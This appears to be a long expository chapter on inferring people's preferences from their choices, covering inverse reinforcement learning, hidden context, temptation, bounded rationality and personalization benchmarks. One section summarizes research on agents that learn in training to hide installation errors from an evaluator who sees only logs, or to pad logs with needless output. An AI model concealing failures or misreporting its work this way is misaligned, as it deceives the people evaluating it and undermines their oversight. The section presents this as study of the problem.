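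If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, a few experiments are enough to infer how much an agent values each state relative to the others. The first experiments find the best and worst states by comparing candidates in pairs and eliminating half each round. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If it would accept up to a 30% risk of the worst state, it values its current state at 70% of the way from worst to best. For 1,000 states, fewer than thirty experiments would place every state to within 1% of that range. However, each experiment reveals what the agent would do in all 1,000 states, and psychologists don't get that much information from a human volunteer.

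Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where the best square was worth 10. With only one maze to learn from, even the best of their many methods misjudged some square by more than 5 on average. Train strikes and house moves are natural experiments of this kind, but an assistant usually cannot arrange them and must decide what to ask instead.

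### Options and circumstances missing from the record

An observer who doesn't know which dishes were available may misread the diner's orders. Suppose the meat dish had sold out on four of the seven evenings when she ordered vegetarian. Those four orders are not evidence of her preference. Without them, she chose each dish three times, and the estimated log-odds fall from 0.85 to zero. The opposite mistake is to overlook choices made elsewhere. A streaming service may conclude that a viewer dislikes drama because he only watches comedies there, even though he watches drama every night on another service.

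Circumstances can mislead in the same way. Suppose the vegetarian dish is a soup that she orders on every cold evening and never on a warm one, and seven of the ten evenings were cold. The estimate of 0.85 fits neither kind of evening, and an assistant that relies on it will keep offering her soup on warm evenings.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the preference model doesn't receive as input. The weather is hidden context in this example, and so is each annotator's identity when a developer pools many annotators' choices. They prove that with unlimited comparisons between random pairs, standard reward-model training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

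Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by one unit and 20% better off by ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without the mention in 80% of comparisons, so training ranks that answer higher.

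More comparisons would not help, because each user reports which answer is better but not by how much. If the poorer students gained only two units, the mention would do more harm than good on average, but the comparisons would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average value. The problem disappears if the hidden context only adds noise to each option, drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution, which is roughly what McFadden assumed. It is serious when a minority cares much more than the majority about particular options.

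One approach is to estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the choices. Researchers tested this on a public set of chatbot comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each comparison. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. The method therefore detected that information was missing but couldn't identify it.

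They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, while the best cautious version did so 13% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgments fell only from 68% to 66%.

### When the person judging sees only part of what happened

The chooser can also lack information, as the observer does in those cases. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study human evaluators who rate an AI agent's work after seeing only part of it. In their model, the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened, then makes a noisily rational choice between the agent's attempts based on how good they seem under that belief.

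In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can run the second installation with error messages switched off. If that installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never attempted it. An evaluator who rarely suspects a hidden failure will rate this log above one that shows an error, so the agent learns in training to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

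A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the evaluator takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if a given outcome always produces the same log, and training favours a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, the trained policy must show at least one of these faults.

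Modelling what the evaluator could see may not be enough to identify their preferences. Suppose a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, and the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely. The ratings then reveal only the average value the evaluator places on the two cases. If that average is 5, the evaluator may value both at 5, or may value the installation at 0 with the messages on and at 10 with them off. An AI that settles on the second explanation would have a reason to hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator is correct.

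Lang and colleagues tried both approaches with a simulated evaluator in four small cases. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine which policy was best. The second method also used the evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for a real person. But they prove that when the ratings do determine the best policy, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

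### Why uncertain choices can reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that people's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they don't know all the facts. Nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, whether they care more about public health or freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities may decide differently.

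In the main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor can make two mistakes, treating someone who is healthy or sending home someone who is ill. The best policy is to treat every patient whose probability of a heart attack is above a threshold that depends on how bad the doctor considers each mistake. A doctor who treats everyone above 20% and nobody below it regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the tests were perfect, every patient would be at 0% or 100%, and an observer couldn't tell where the threshold was between the two, however many patients they watched.

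Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions are needed to locate the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 74 decisions will locate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740, because the clear cases add almost no information.

These numbers are low partly because the doctor in the model never makes a random slip, and the observer knows each patient's true probability. Laidlaw and Russell do allow for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence. If the observer knows the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer has to work out which evidence the doctor ignores, the number can grow with the square of the precision required, so halving the error takes up to four times as many decisions. Laidlaw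 and Russell also assume the doctor weighs risks by their probabilities, which people often don't.

The result is consistent with that of Lang and colleagues, whose evaluator is also uncertain, because the doctor's uncertainty varies from one patient to the next. The doctor's decisions therefore show how the doctor trades one mistake against the other at many different odds. The software evaluator reads the same log with the same 50–50 belief every time, so the ratings reveal only one average. If some logs indicated a higher chance of a hidden error than others, the ratings could begin to separate the two values.

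### Borrowing evidence from other people

An observer can learn more from a few choices by first learning how other people choose. Without that knowledge, even ten choices between two dishes reveal little about a customer's preference between them. Suppose a restaurant's records show that one customer in ten is a vegetarian who orders the vegetarian dish 99% of the time, and that the rest order it 30% of the time. A new customer who orders it once has a 27% chance of being a vegetarian. After three such orders in a row, the chance is 80%, and after four it is 93%. The restaurant can then predict that she won't want the chicken or a dessert made with gelatine, although it has never offered her either.

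The same prior can lead to the wrong conclusion about someone unusual. Suppose one customer in a thousand eats fish and chicken but never beef. If beef is the only meat on the menu, she orders exactly as a vegetarian would. Vegetarians are a hundred times as common, so the restaurant will think she is a hundred times more likely to be a vegetarian than to eat fish and chicken but not beef. More orders from the same menu won't change that.

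Putting fish on the menu would let her show that she isn't a vegetarian. If she orders fish half the time and vegetarians order it 1% of the time, one fish order cuts the odds that she is a vegetarian from 100:1 to 2:1, and a second makes the odds 25:1 against. But a restaurant that shows each customer only the dishes it expects that customer to like will never offer her fish, so she would do better at one that knew less about its other customers.

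The prior also cannot help with a kind of person who is missing from the records, just as it could not help with Lee's scruple, which was not listed. Pooled records can also include too few people of one kind, as the college chatbot's records did.

### Language models that learn from a few examples

Large language models have learned from the writing of many people, so they start with something like a population prior for each new user. *FSPO* (2025) strengthens this prior by training a model on the preferences of many simulated users to adapt to a new user from a few labelled pairs of answers. In a role-play test with 1,500 users, the trained model won 82.6% of automated comparisons, compared with 63.2% for a model that only received the same kind of examples in its prompt.

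Training appears to have raised scores more than extra examples did. With four examples, prompting alone scored 66.6% and 61.9% on two measures, while the trained model scored 78.4% and 71.3%. Doubling the examples to eight raised each of the trained model's scores by only about two points. *CIDER* (2026) applies a similar test to privacy and uses 12 language models to predict what a user would agree to share. It compares predictions based on the user's decisions in one, four, five or six earlier situations with predictions made without any history.

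Other tests hide the evidence in a long conversation. The benchmark PrefEval, from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), uses questions whose obvious answer is wrong for the user. For example, a user who has said they don't like jazz later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a generic guide would recommend a jazz club. Users state some preferences explicitly, but the model has to infer others from what they chose or said.

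In PersonaMem, the benchmark from *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), preferences also change over time as things happen to the user. It has 20 invented people, more than 180 conversation histories and about 6,000 questions. The histories run from 10 to 60 sessions, and the longest contain about a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, according to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026). *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) has more than 1,000 people and 26,000 preferences, most of them implied. Some preferences go against the stereotype for that kind of person, which tests whether a model gives too much weight to its prior. The researchers wrote the personas, so they know the right answers, which nobody knew for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. But invented people may be more consistent than real ones.

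*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tests assistants that operate software for a user over several sessions. Only some requests contain a cue to the relevant preference. The test items cover recall, induction (inferring a preference) and transfer (applying it elsewhere). The table gives the scores of models that received the whole history.

| Model | Average score, with cue | Average score, without cue | Transfer score, without cue |
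|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.7 | 44.0 | 14.2 |
| Gemma4-12B | 64.1 | 33.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5 | 58.8 | 40.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.7 | 29.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 28.7 | 18.7 |

Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are probably out of date, but all five models scored much lower without a cue. A common remedy is to search the history and give the model only the passages that resemble the request. This raised every model's average score by 0.2 to 6.7 points when there was a cue and lowered it by 5 to 16 points when there wasn't. Such a search can easily miss a preference that the user revealed while talking about something else.

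A wrong answer in such a test may mean that the model lost track of the evidence or that it failed to draw the inference. *HorizonBench* (2026) separates the two with 200 matched items. In one version, the history describes an event in the user's life that changed a preference, and the model must infer the change. The other version adds a sentence in which the user states the new preference. A model that succeeds only on the second version can find the evidence but can't infer the preference from the event.

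*ComPASS* (2026), a test of AI companions that offer social support, found that a longer record can make some models perform worse. It scored each model on a user's last three interactions, with and without the earlier ones. All the models with more than 100 billion parameters did better with the history, and all the small general-purpose models did worse. A small model that the researchers had trained on simulated long-term interactions also improved, so the history contained useful evidence that the other small models failed to exploit.

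## How can a mistake be told apart from a preference?

The central method is to include the person's likely errors in the choice model and infer the errors and preferences together. Each hypothesis pairs something the person might want with a way they might fail to get it. Bayes' rule then applies to these pairs as it did to the diner's two dishes.

The family in this example bought the cheapest printer without working out what three years of ink would cost. They may want a low price today or a low total cost over three years, and they may either notice the price of ink or overlook it. Suppose an observer starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, and that a family buys the printer that looks better to it 90% of the time (the numbers are invented). Three of the four kinds of family then buy the cheap printer 90% of the time, while a family that wants a low total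 cost and notices the price of ink buys it 10% of the time.

The printer breaks, and the family buys another in a shop whose labels show the three-year cost, including ink. This time they choose the more expensive printer with cheap ink. Nobody can overlook the cost of ink here, so a family that wants a low total cost chooses this printer 90% of the time, while a family that wants a low price today chooses it 10% of the time.

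| What the family wants | Price of ink | At the start | After the first purchase | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price today | Notices | 25% | 32% | 8% |
| Low price today | Overlooks | 25% | 32% | 8% |
| Low total cost | Notices | 25% | 4% | 8% |
| Low total cost | Overlooks | 25% | 32% | 75% |

An observer who allows only for random errors has just the two "notices" rows. The purchases then cancel out, and the observer is back at 50–50 on what the family wants. An observer who allows for the oversight is 83% sure that the family wants a low total cost, and can warn them about ink when the next shop has no such labels.

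The second purchase was informative because the observer knew that the label removed the oversight without changing what the family wanted. A model of errors can help distinguish mistakes from preferences only if it predicts where errors will and won't occur.

### Temptation and hyperbolic discounting

Temptation is a good candidate for such a model because it depends on timing. Psychologists often describe it with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that:

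value = r / (1 + kd)

Here r is the size of the reward, d is the delay, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. At k = 1 per day, the person prefers 5 units now to 9 units tomorrow, because the 9 are worth only 4.5 now. Five days before the smaller reward arrives, the person prefers the 9 units, which are then worth 9/7 (1.29), while the 5 are worth 5/6 (0.83). The preference reverses six hours before the smaller reward arrives, when both are worth 4.

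Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting instead, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. If the factor is one half, 5 now is worth more than 9 tomorrow (5 against 4.5). If both are delayed by five more days, the 5 is still worth more (0.156 against 0.141), because both values have shrunk in the same proportion. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite an older proof that only exponential discounting keeps a person's preferences consistent over time. Any other kind can produce preference reversals, which psychologists observe in experiments.

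In their example, buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has −16, and the benefit a step after that has 30. With k = 1 per step, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at purchase, so joining looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The outcome depends on whether people foresee their own change of mind. A naive planner expects to stick to the plan, so she buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated planner knows that she would go home, so she doesn't buy it. An observer who leaves temptation out of the model will wrongly infer that the naive planner values membership for its own sake and that the sophisticated one doesn't care about fitness, when both value fitness equally. Skalse and Abate also prove that, for people who discount in this way,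 behaviour alone may not be enough to determine which policy would be best for them. This is a special case of a more general limit on what can be inferred from behaviour.

### Inferring temptation and false beliefs from a walk

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a method for inferring preferences that takes these errors into account. It was motivated by cases such as a woman who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A model can predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

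The test case is a person walking to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of the same doughnut store, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, and D2 is on the shortest route to the café.

Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, then turns off and eats at a doughnut shop, D2. No simple preference explains this, because she would have gone to the closer shop, D1, if she had wanted a doughnut, and continued to the café if she had wanted to eat there. Beth, who has similar tastes, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids D2.

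Evans and colleagues give each restaurant an immediate reward on arrival and a delayed reward one step later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while the café gives 0 on arrival and 10 one step later. Let k be 1 per step.

- At the start, D2 is four steps away and worth 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33. The café is six steps away and worth 10/8 = 1.25, so Alice heads for the café.
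- At the door of D2, the doughnut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5. The café is two steps further on and worth 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in.
- Beth foresees that the short route will end at D2, which is worth 0.33 to her at the start. D1 is three steps away and worth 0.5. The detour reaches the café in eight steps and is worth 10/10 = 1, so she takes the detour.

Without the detour, Beth would go straight to D1. But if the café gave her more than 20 instead of 10, she could trust herself to walk past the doughnuts and would take the short route.

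We can therefore infer something about how much Alice likes the café from her walk. Given these doughnuts and no random slips, she would take this path only if the café's reward were between 4 and 20. Below 4 she would have gone to D1, and above 20 she would have resisted D2.

The full method has five unknowns: the rewards of the restaurants, the person's beliefs about which ones are open, the kind of planner (naive, sophisticated or not tempted), the discounting constant k, and a noise parameter that serves as β. Evans and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to every combination on a grid of values, with a prior that treats all values within fixed limits as equally likely. For each combination, a program plans the walk as a person fitting that combination would, which gives the probability of the observed steps.

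The program calculates the value of each move by predicting the person's later moves, so it is recursive. The naive and sophisticated planners differ in one term of this prediction. The naive planner measures all delays from today, even when she imagines standing outside D2. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero at each imagined step, so she predicts the temptation correctly.

For Alice's walk, the method finds two possible explanations: either her choices are very noisy, or she is a naive planner who likes the café more than the doughnuts, though not by too much. Beth's walk has a further explanation if the noodle shop on her route is closed and she may not know it. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. In that case, what we can infer about how much she likes noodles depends on what she believed about the shop. The walk suggests that she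 likes noodles a lot if she firmly believed the shop was open, but it gives no evidence of whether she likes them if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then applied the method to three lunches by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking Beth's detour. An observer who counts visits would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts and would have to dismiss the detour as a random error. The full method gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because avoiding temptation explains the detour and giving in to it can explain the other two lunches. The probability rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

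### How the explanations compared with people's

Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks because there were no real walkers whose preferences could be looked up. The researchers assumed that people are good at understanding one another in simple, everyday situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and saw two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's walk or Beth's on a scale from 1 to 3. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They gave lower ratings to explanations such as a wish for variety or a long walk.

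The second experiment removed the background information, so the walker might not know which places were open, and the two doughnut branches might differ in quality. The noodle shop on Beth's route was closed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. The method's three leading explanations matched people's in each case, but temptation no longer came first. People more often suggested that Alice hadn't known about D1 or liked D2 better, or that Beth had been on her way to buy noodles.

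The method ranks temptation lower because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. The same reasoning applies to every inference of this kind. Suppose that ignorance of D1 would explain the walk for half of all possible rewards, and temptation for a twentieth of them. With equal priors, ignorance is then ten times as likely. Evidence from earlier lunches can reverse this ranking by showing that the rewards are in the narrow range, as it did in the first experiment.

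In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred the café. That is close to the method's 59%, but the margin of error is seven points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. It is more impressive when compared with simple counting, which puts the doughnuts ahead two to one.

In these experiments, the method reaches roughly the same conclusions as people do. The experiments can't show whether those conclusions are right about a real person, and Evans and colleagues list better benchmarks than human opinion as a priority for later work.

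### Thinking has a price

Alice erred because of how she weighed the future, while Lee Sedol erred because he couldn't search far enough ahead. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, asks how a superintelligent machine would interpret such limits. It would be wrong to infer that people aren't interested in curing cancer from the fact that they haven't cured it.

On the classical view, a rational person takes the best available action, however hard it is to find. One proposal, resource rationality, is that a rational person follows the best available procedure for choosing, taking into account the time and effort of thinking. A family that values its time at $20 an hour is better off picking a printer quickly than spending two hours comparing printers to save $30. An observer who ignores the time needed to compare them would wrongly conclude that the family doesn't care about saving $30.

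Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, explain why a list of known biases is not enough. Classical rationality makes predictions for any situation, but many of them are false. Predictions based on the biases that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s are more accurate in situations already studied, but it is hard to know which bias will apply in a new one. Resource rationality is an attempt to derive the biases from a general principle, so that an observer can predict them.

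Griffiths illustrates this with people's habit of overestimating rare disasters. Suppose someone judges a gamble by imagining a few possible outcomes. In Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers, someone who imagined each outcome as often as it really occurs would have to imagine 38 outcomes to be 99.9% sure of including the bullet. Griffiths says that when people can imagine only a few outcomes, it is better to imagine each in proportion to its probability times its importance. If death matters a thousand times as much as surviving the round, a single imagined outcome will then be the bullet 99.5% of the time.

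This shortcut makes unlikely disasters seem more likely than they are. Someone who refuses to go snorkelling may therefore love the sea but overestimate the danger from sharks. An observer who knows how the shortcut works would expect her to enjoy a swimming pool, where she wouldn't think of sharks.

The time people spend thinking can be evidence too. Ho and Griffiths describe a study in which people chose among three snacks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People looked longer at the snacks they valued more. A model in which each glance takes effort and gives a noisy estimate of a snack's value can explain this, because the best snacks are the ones worth examining closely. Economists have a related theory called rational inattention, in which learning the facts takes effort. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have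 built this theory into IRL to estimate from the same choices both what people want and how much effort it takes them to learn the facts.

Resource rationality doesn't explain every mistake. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even though they know better, Griffiths replied that he didn't claim to explain all such behaviour. The theory can also explain too much, because an observer who is free to assume how much effort thinking takes could make almost any blunder look like a sensible way to save effort. The observer has to estimate that effort from something other than the blunder, such as the person's behaviour on other problems.

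### Estimating how far ahead someone plans

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) represents the limit on a person's thinking as a latent inference budget. This is the amount of computation the person does before acting, such as the number of moves they look ahead. Nobody observes the budget, so the method infers it along with the person's goals.

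A walker goes to an orange star when both it and a blue star are easy to reach. When the way to the orange star is harder to find, she goes to the blue one, although the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. Noisy rationality can't explain this switch, because in its formula her choice depends only on what each option is really worth, and that hasn't changed. The only difference is how far she has to search to find the route.

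The method needs a planning program that can give an answer whenever it is stopped and gives better answers the longer it runs. One long run then shows what the planner would have chosen with any smaller budget. Suppose that, at one junction, a search of up to four steps favours left and a deeper search favours right. At another junction, the answer changes from left to right only at the ninth step. Someone who goes right at the first junction and left at the second is probably looking five to eight steps ahead. A few decisions can therefore reveal a lot about a person's budget, but only if they come at points where different budgets lead to different choices.

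Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The table shows how often each approach gave the right answer. In the maze and in chess, the answer was the next move. In the colour game, it was the colour a speaker was describing.

| Task | Inferred budget | Best rival with an inferred parameter | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated agents | 44% | 20% | 5% (no look-ahead) |
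| Colour game, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.3% (literal meaning only) |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.3% (literal meaning only) |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% | 42.06% (imitation without search) |

The maze had five exits with different rewards, and the simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these planning budgets almost perfectly. The rival model, noisy rationality, gave much the same β for all five agents, so it did not distinguish between them. But the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed, which real people won't. Since the method had the budgets right, Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the rewards, which means that preferences were harder to recover than planning budgets even under these ideal conditions.

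In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. The data covered nearly 47,000 rounds between human players. The budget is the number of times a player reasons about how the other will interpret a word. For example, a speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better match for "purple". The inferred budgets were plausible, since the weakest pairs seemed to use words literally and stronger pairs sometimes allowed for the listener's reasoning. But using these budgets hardly improved the predictions, and made them slightly worse when the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty.

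In chess, the researchers trained their program on about 6 million human moves, then estimated budgets (the amount of search before a move) from another 75,000 moves that came with the players' ratings and time limits. The rival method also used search, and varied how strongly a player's first instincts guided it. Inferring the budget did better by only 0.4 percentage points. More interestingly, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, although nothing in the method required this.

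The chess result supports using the budget to measure how hard people think. It doesn't test preference inference, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win. Knowing the budget may be enough for an assistant that already knows the goal. In MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob suggests that an AI could use a person's past behaviour to predict a mistake and offer a better way before they make it.

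### Things people overlook

A person can also plan badly because they left something out of the plan. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. Including an object in the picture takes mental effort, so a driver tends to include it only if it would improve the plan enough to justify that effort. For example, a driver who is overtaking notices a car in the passing lane and ignores one parked at the roadside. Habit also affects what drivers include, so someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice, while someone from southern California may not.

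One simulation tested standard IRL on a driver who tends to ignore ice in a small grid world. IRL could explain the driving by a liking for ice, random errors and a different discount rate, but even the best fit was poor. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this case, the behaviour itself could distinguish a driver who doesn't notice the ice from one who likes it.

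With 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 drives each, the method estimated attention biases about traffic cones and ice well, but did worse on biases about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that nearly every driver attends to it, whatever their habits. In a more realistic simulator with ten scenes from recorded traffic, twelve minutes of driving was enough to estimate three other biases. All these drivers were simulated, though, and the researchers gave the method the true rewards, so it only had to infer the drivers' biases, not their preferences as well.

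### Learning whose behaviour to trust

When several people do the same task, comparing them can show who is good at it. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) describes a program that learned chess endgames from human moves without knowing the rules. The researchers sorted the players into five groups by rating, and the program estimated each group's expertise from the moves alone. The estimates rose with rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two differed by only 0.0001.

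Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, apply the idea to rewards. They assume that all the demonstrators are trying to achieve the same thing but make both random and systematic errors. A personal β accounts for each demonstrator's random slips, and a personal distortion added to the shared reward represents their systematic bias. The method adjusts each distortion until the distorted reward reproduces that person's behaviour, and adjusts the shared reward to fit everyone, giving more weight to people with a high β.

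In simulated grid worlds with five flawed demonstrators, policies from Beliaev and Pedarsani's method scored 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. The gain was largest when the demonstrators were consistent but biased, the case where random noise describes their errors worst. Standard IRL can't do better than the average demonstrator in this setting because it matches their average behaviour. On two Atari games, with play from both a trained program and human players, the method scored 17% above a standard IRL method. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked whether the method had found the right rewards only in the grid worlds, and they offer no guarantee that it will.

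The method treats whatever people have in common as the reward and any differences between them as error. Suppose three equally reliable commuters drive as if a left turn were worth −0.9, −0.7 and −0.2. The method would put the shared value near the average, −0.6, and treat the third commuter's difference of +0.4 as a mistake, although she may just mind left turns less. If every family buying a printer overlooks the price of ink, the method includes that oversight in the shared reward. Comparing people therefore works well for tasks with an agreed goal, such as winning at chess, but badly for matters of taste or mistakes that everyone makes.

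### Fitting several errors at once

Real behaviour can combine all these errors. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fit five of them together: discounting, planning only one step ahead on some decisions, imprecise choice, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional lapses unrelated to the options. They study language models playing games in which private and common interests conflict. In one game, each player can keep money or put it into a pot that benefits everyone.

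The preferences to infer are the weights a player puts on its own payoff, the other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. Cooperation alone doesn't reveal these weights. A player may contribute because it values the others' welfare or because it expects them to contribute in return. A player that keeps its money may be considering only the current round.

Fitting preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning did. A model fitted to one game also predicted play in the others to some extent, which suggests that the weights did more than summarize one set of moves. Fifteen standard tests of social preferences predicted play in the games less consistently. The researchers had also told each language model what to value, using 24 different profiles, and the inferred weights broadly matched these instructions. This is a partial check on the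 method that is rarely possible with people. But a language model can fail to follow its instructions, so a mismatch may mean either that the method inferred the wrong weights or that the model didn't adopt the values it was given.

### The losing move

The same approach applies to the losing Go move that Russell uses to illustrate the whole problem. The earlier calculation considered one such move and two possible aims. A fuller one includes the sound moves around it and a third kind of player, the tactful loser, who wants to lose but hides it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player who wants to win makes a losing move 2% of the time, an open loser 50% of the time, and a tactful loser 5% of the time. The observer sees ten sound moves and one losing move.

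| Player | Calculation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win | 0.98¹⁰ × 0.02 | 0.0163 |
| Open loser | 0.5¹⁰ × 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Tactful loser | 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05 | 0.0299 |

The record favours a player who was trying to win over one who was openly trying to lose by about 33 to 1, because someone who didn't mind being obvious would be very unlikely to have played ten sound moves. But it favours a player who was trying to lose tactfully over one who was trying to win by about 1.8 to 1.

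Watching more moves would help only slowly. Each losing move multiplies the odds that the player is a tactful loser by 2.5, and it takes about thirty sound moves to cancel that out. If the player does want to win, the observer would typically need around 250 moves, or about two games, to favour the explanation that they do by 20 to 1.

Planning depth seems to offer a quicker test, because a player who wants to win should make losing moves mainly in positions that are too deep to read. Suppose one position in five is this deep. The would-be winner makes a losing move in 9.6% of the deep positions and 0.1% of the others, which still averages 2%, while the tactful loser makes one in 5% of positions of either kind. Suppose also that eight of the ten sound moves came in easy positions. If the losing move came in a deep position, the would-be winner is now 2.6 times as likely as the tactful loser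 to produce this record. If it came in an easy position, the tactful loser is 37 times as likely to produce it.

But a skilful tactful loser would know this too, and would play losing moves only in deep positions, where they look like honest mistakes. If she does so in a quarter of those positions, her average is still 5%, and a losing move in a deep position again favours deliberate losing over an honest mistake by about 1.8 to 1.

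The observer therefore has to rely on the setting, which informs the prior. In a title match, the observer might assume that out of 1,000 players, 998 want to win, one is an open loser and one is a tactful loser. After the eleven moves, the probability of a tactful loser is 0.2%. For a father playing his young daughter, the observer might start at 30% for wanting to win, 10% for losing openly and 60% for losing tactfully. The same eleven moves then give a 78% probability that he is losing on purpose and hiding it, and a 21% probability that he made a mistake.

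## Could unlimited observation settle what a person wants?

After eleven moves of Go, the observer still needed to know the setting to tell an honest mistake from a tactful loss. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of watching removes the need for this kind of outside help. They consider an observer who knows a person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, and what each action leads to. Even this observer can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about how the person chooses.

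### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann call the choice model a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness, and the reward function contains everything the person wants. The observer has to split the policy into these two parts. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

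The proof that every reward function is compatible with every policy takes four steps.

1. Take the policy the observer has seen, and any reward function at all, however absurd.
2. Define a planner that ignores its input and always returns this policy.
3. Give this planner the chosen reward function. It returns the observed policy, so the two are compatible.
4. None of these steps depended on which reward function it was, so every reward function passes.

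Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial. Nobody believes that people choose by ignoring what they want, so the proof can look like a trick, but the problem remains even if the observer also takes other planners seriously, as a small example shows.

A woman takes her umbrella when the forecast is for rain and leaves it at home when the forecast is dry. With two forecasts and two options, there are four possible policies. Suppose the observer thinks she might want to stay dry, to get wet, or to keep her hands free. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each want, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. Whichever want she has, exactly 16 of them produce the policy she follows. If the observer considers all 64 planners equally likely, her behaviour has a likelihood of 25% whatever she wants, so Bayes' rule leaves the observer's prior over her wants unchanged.

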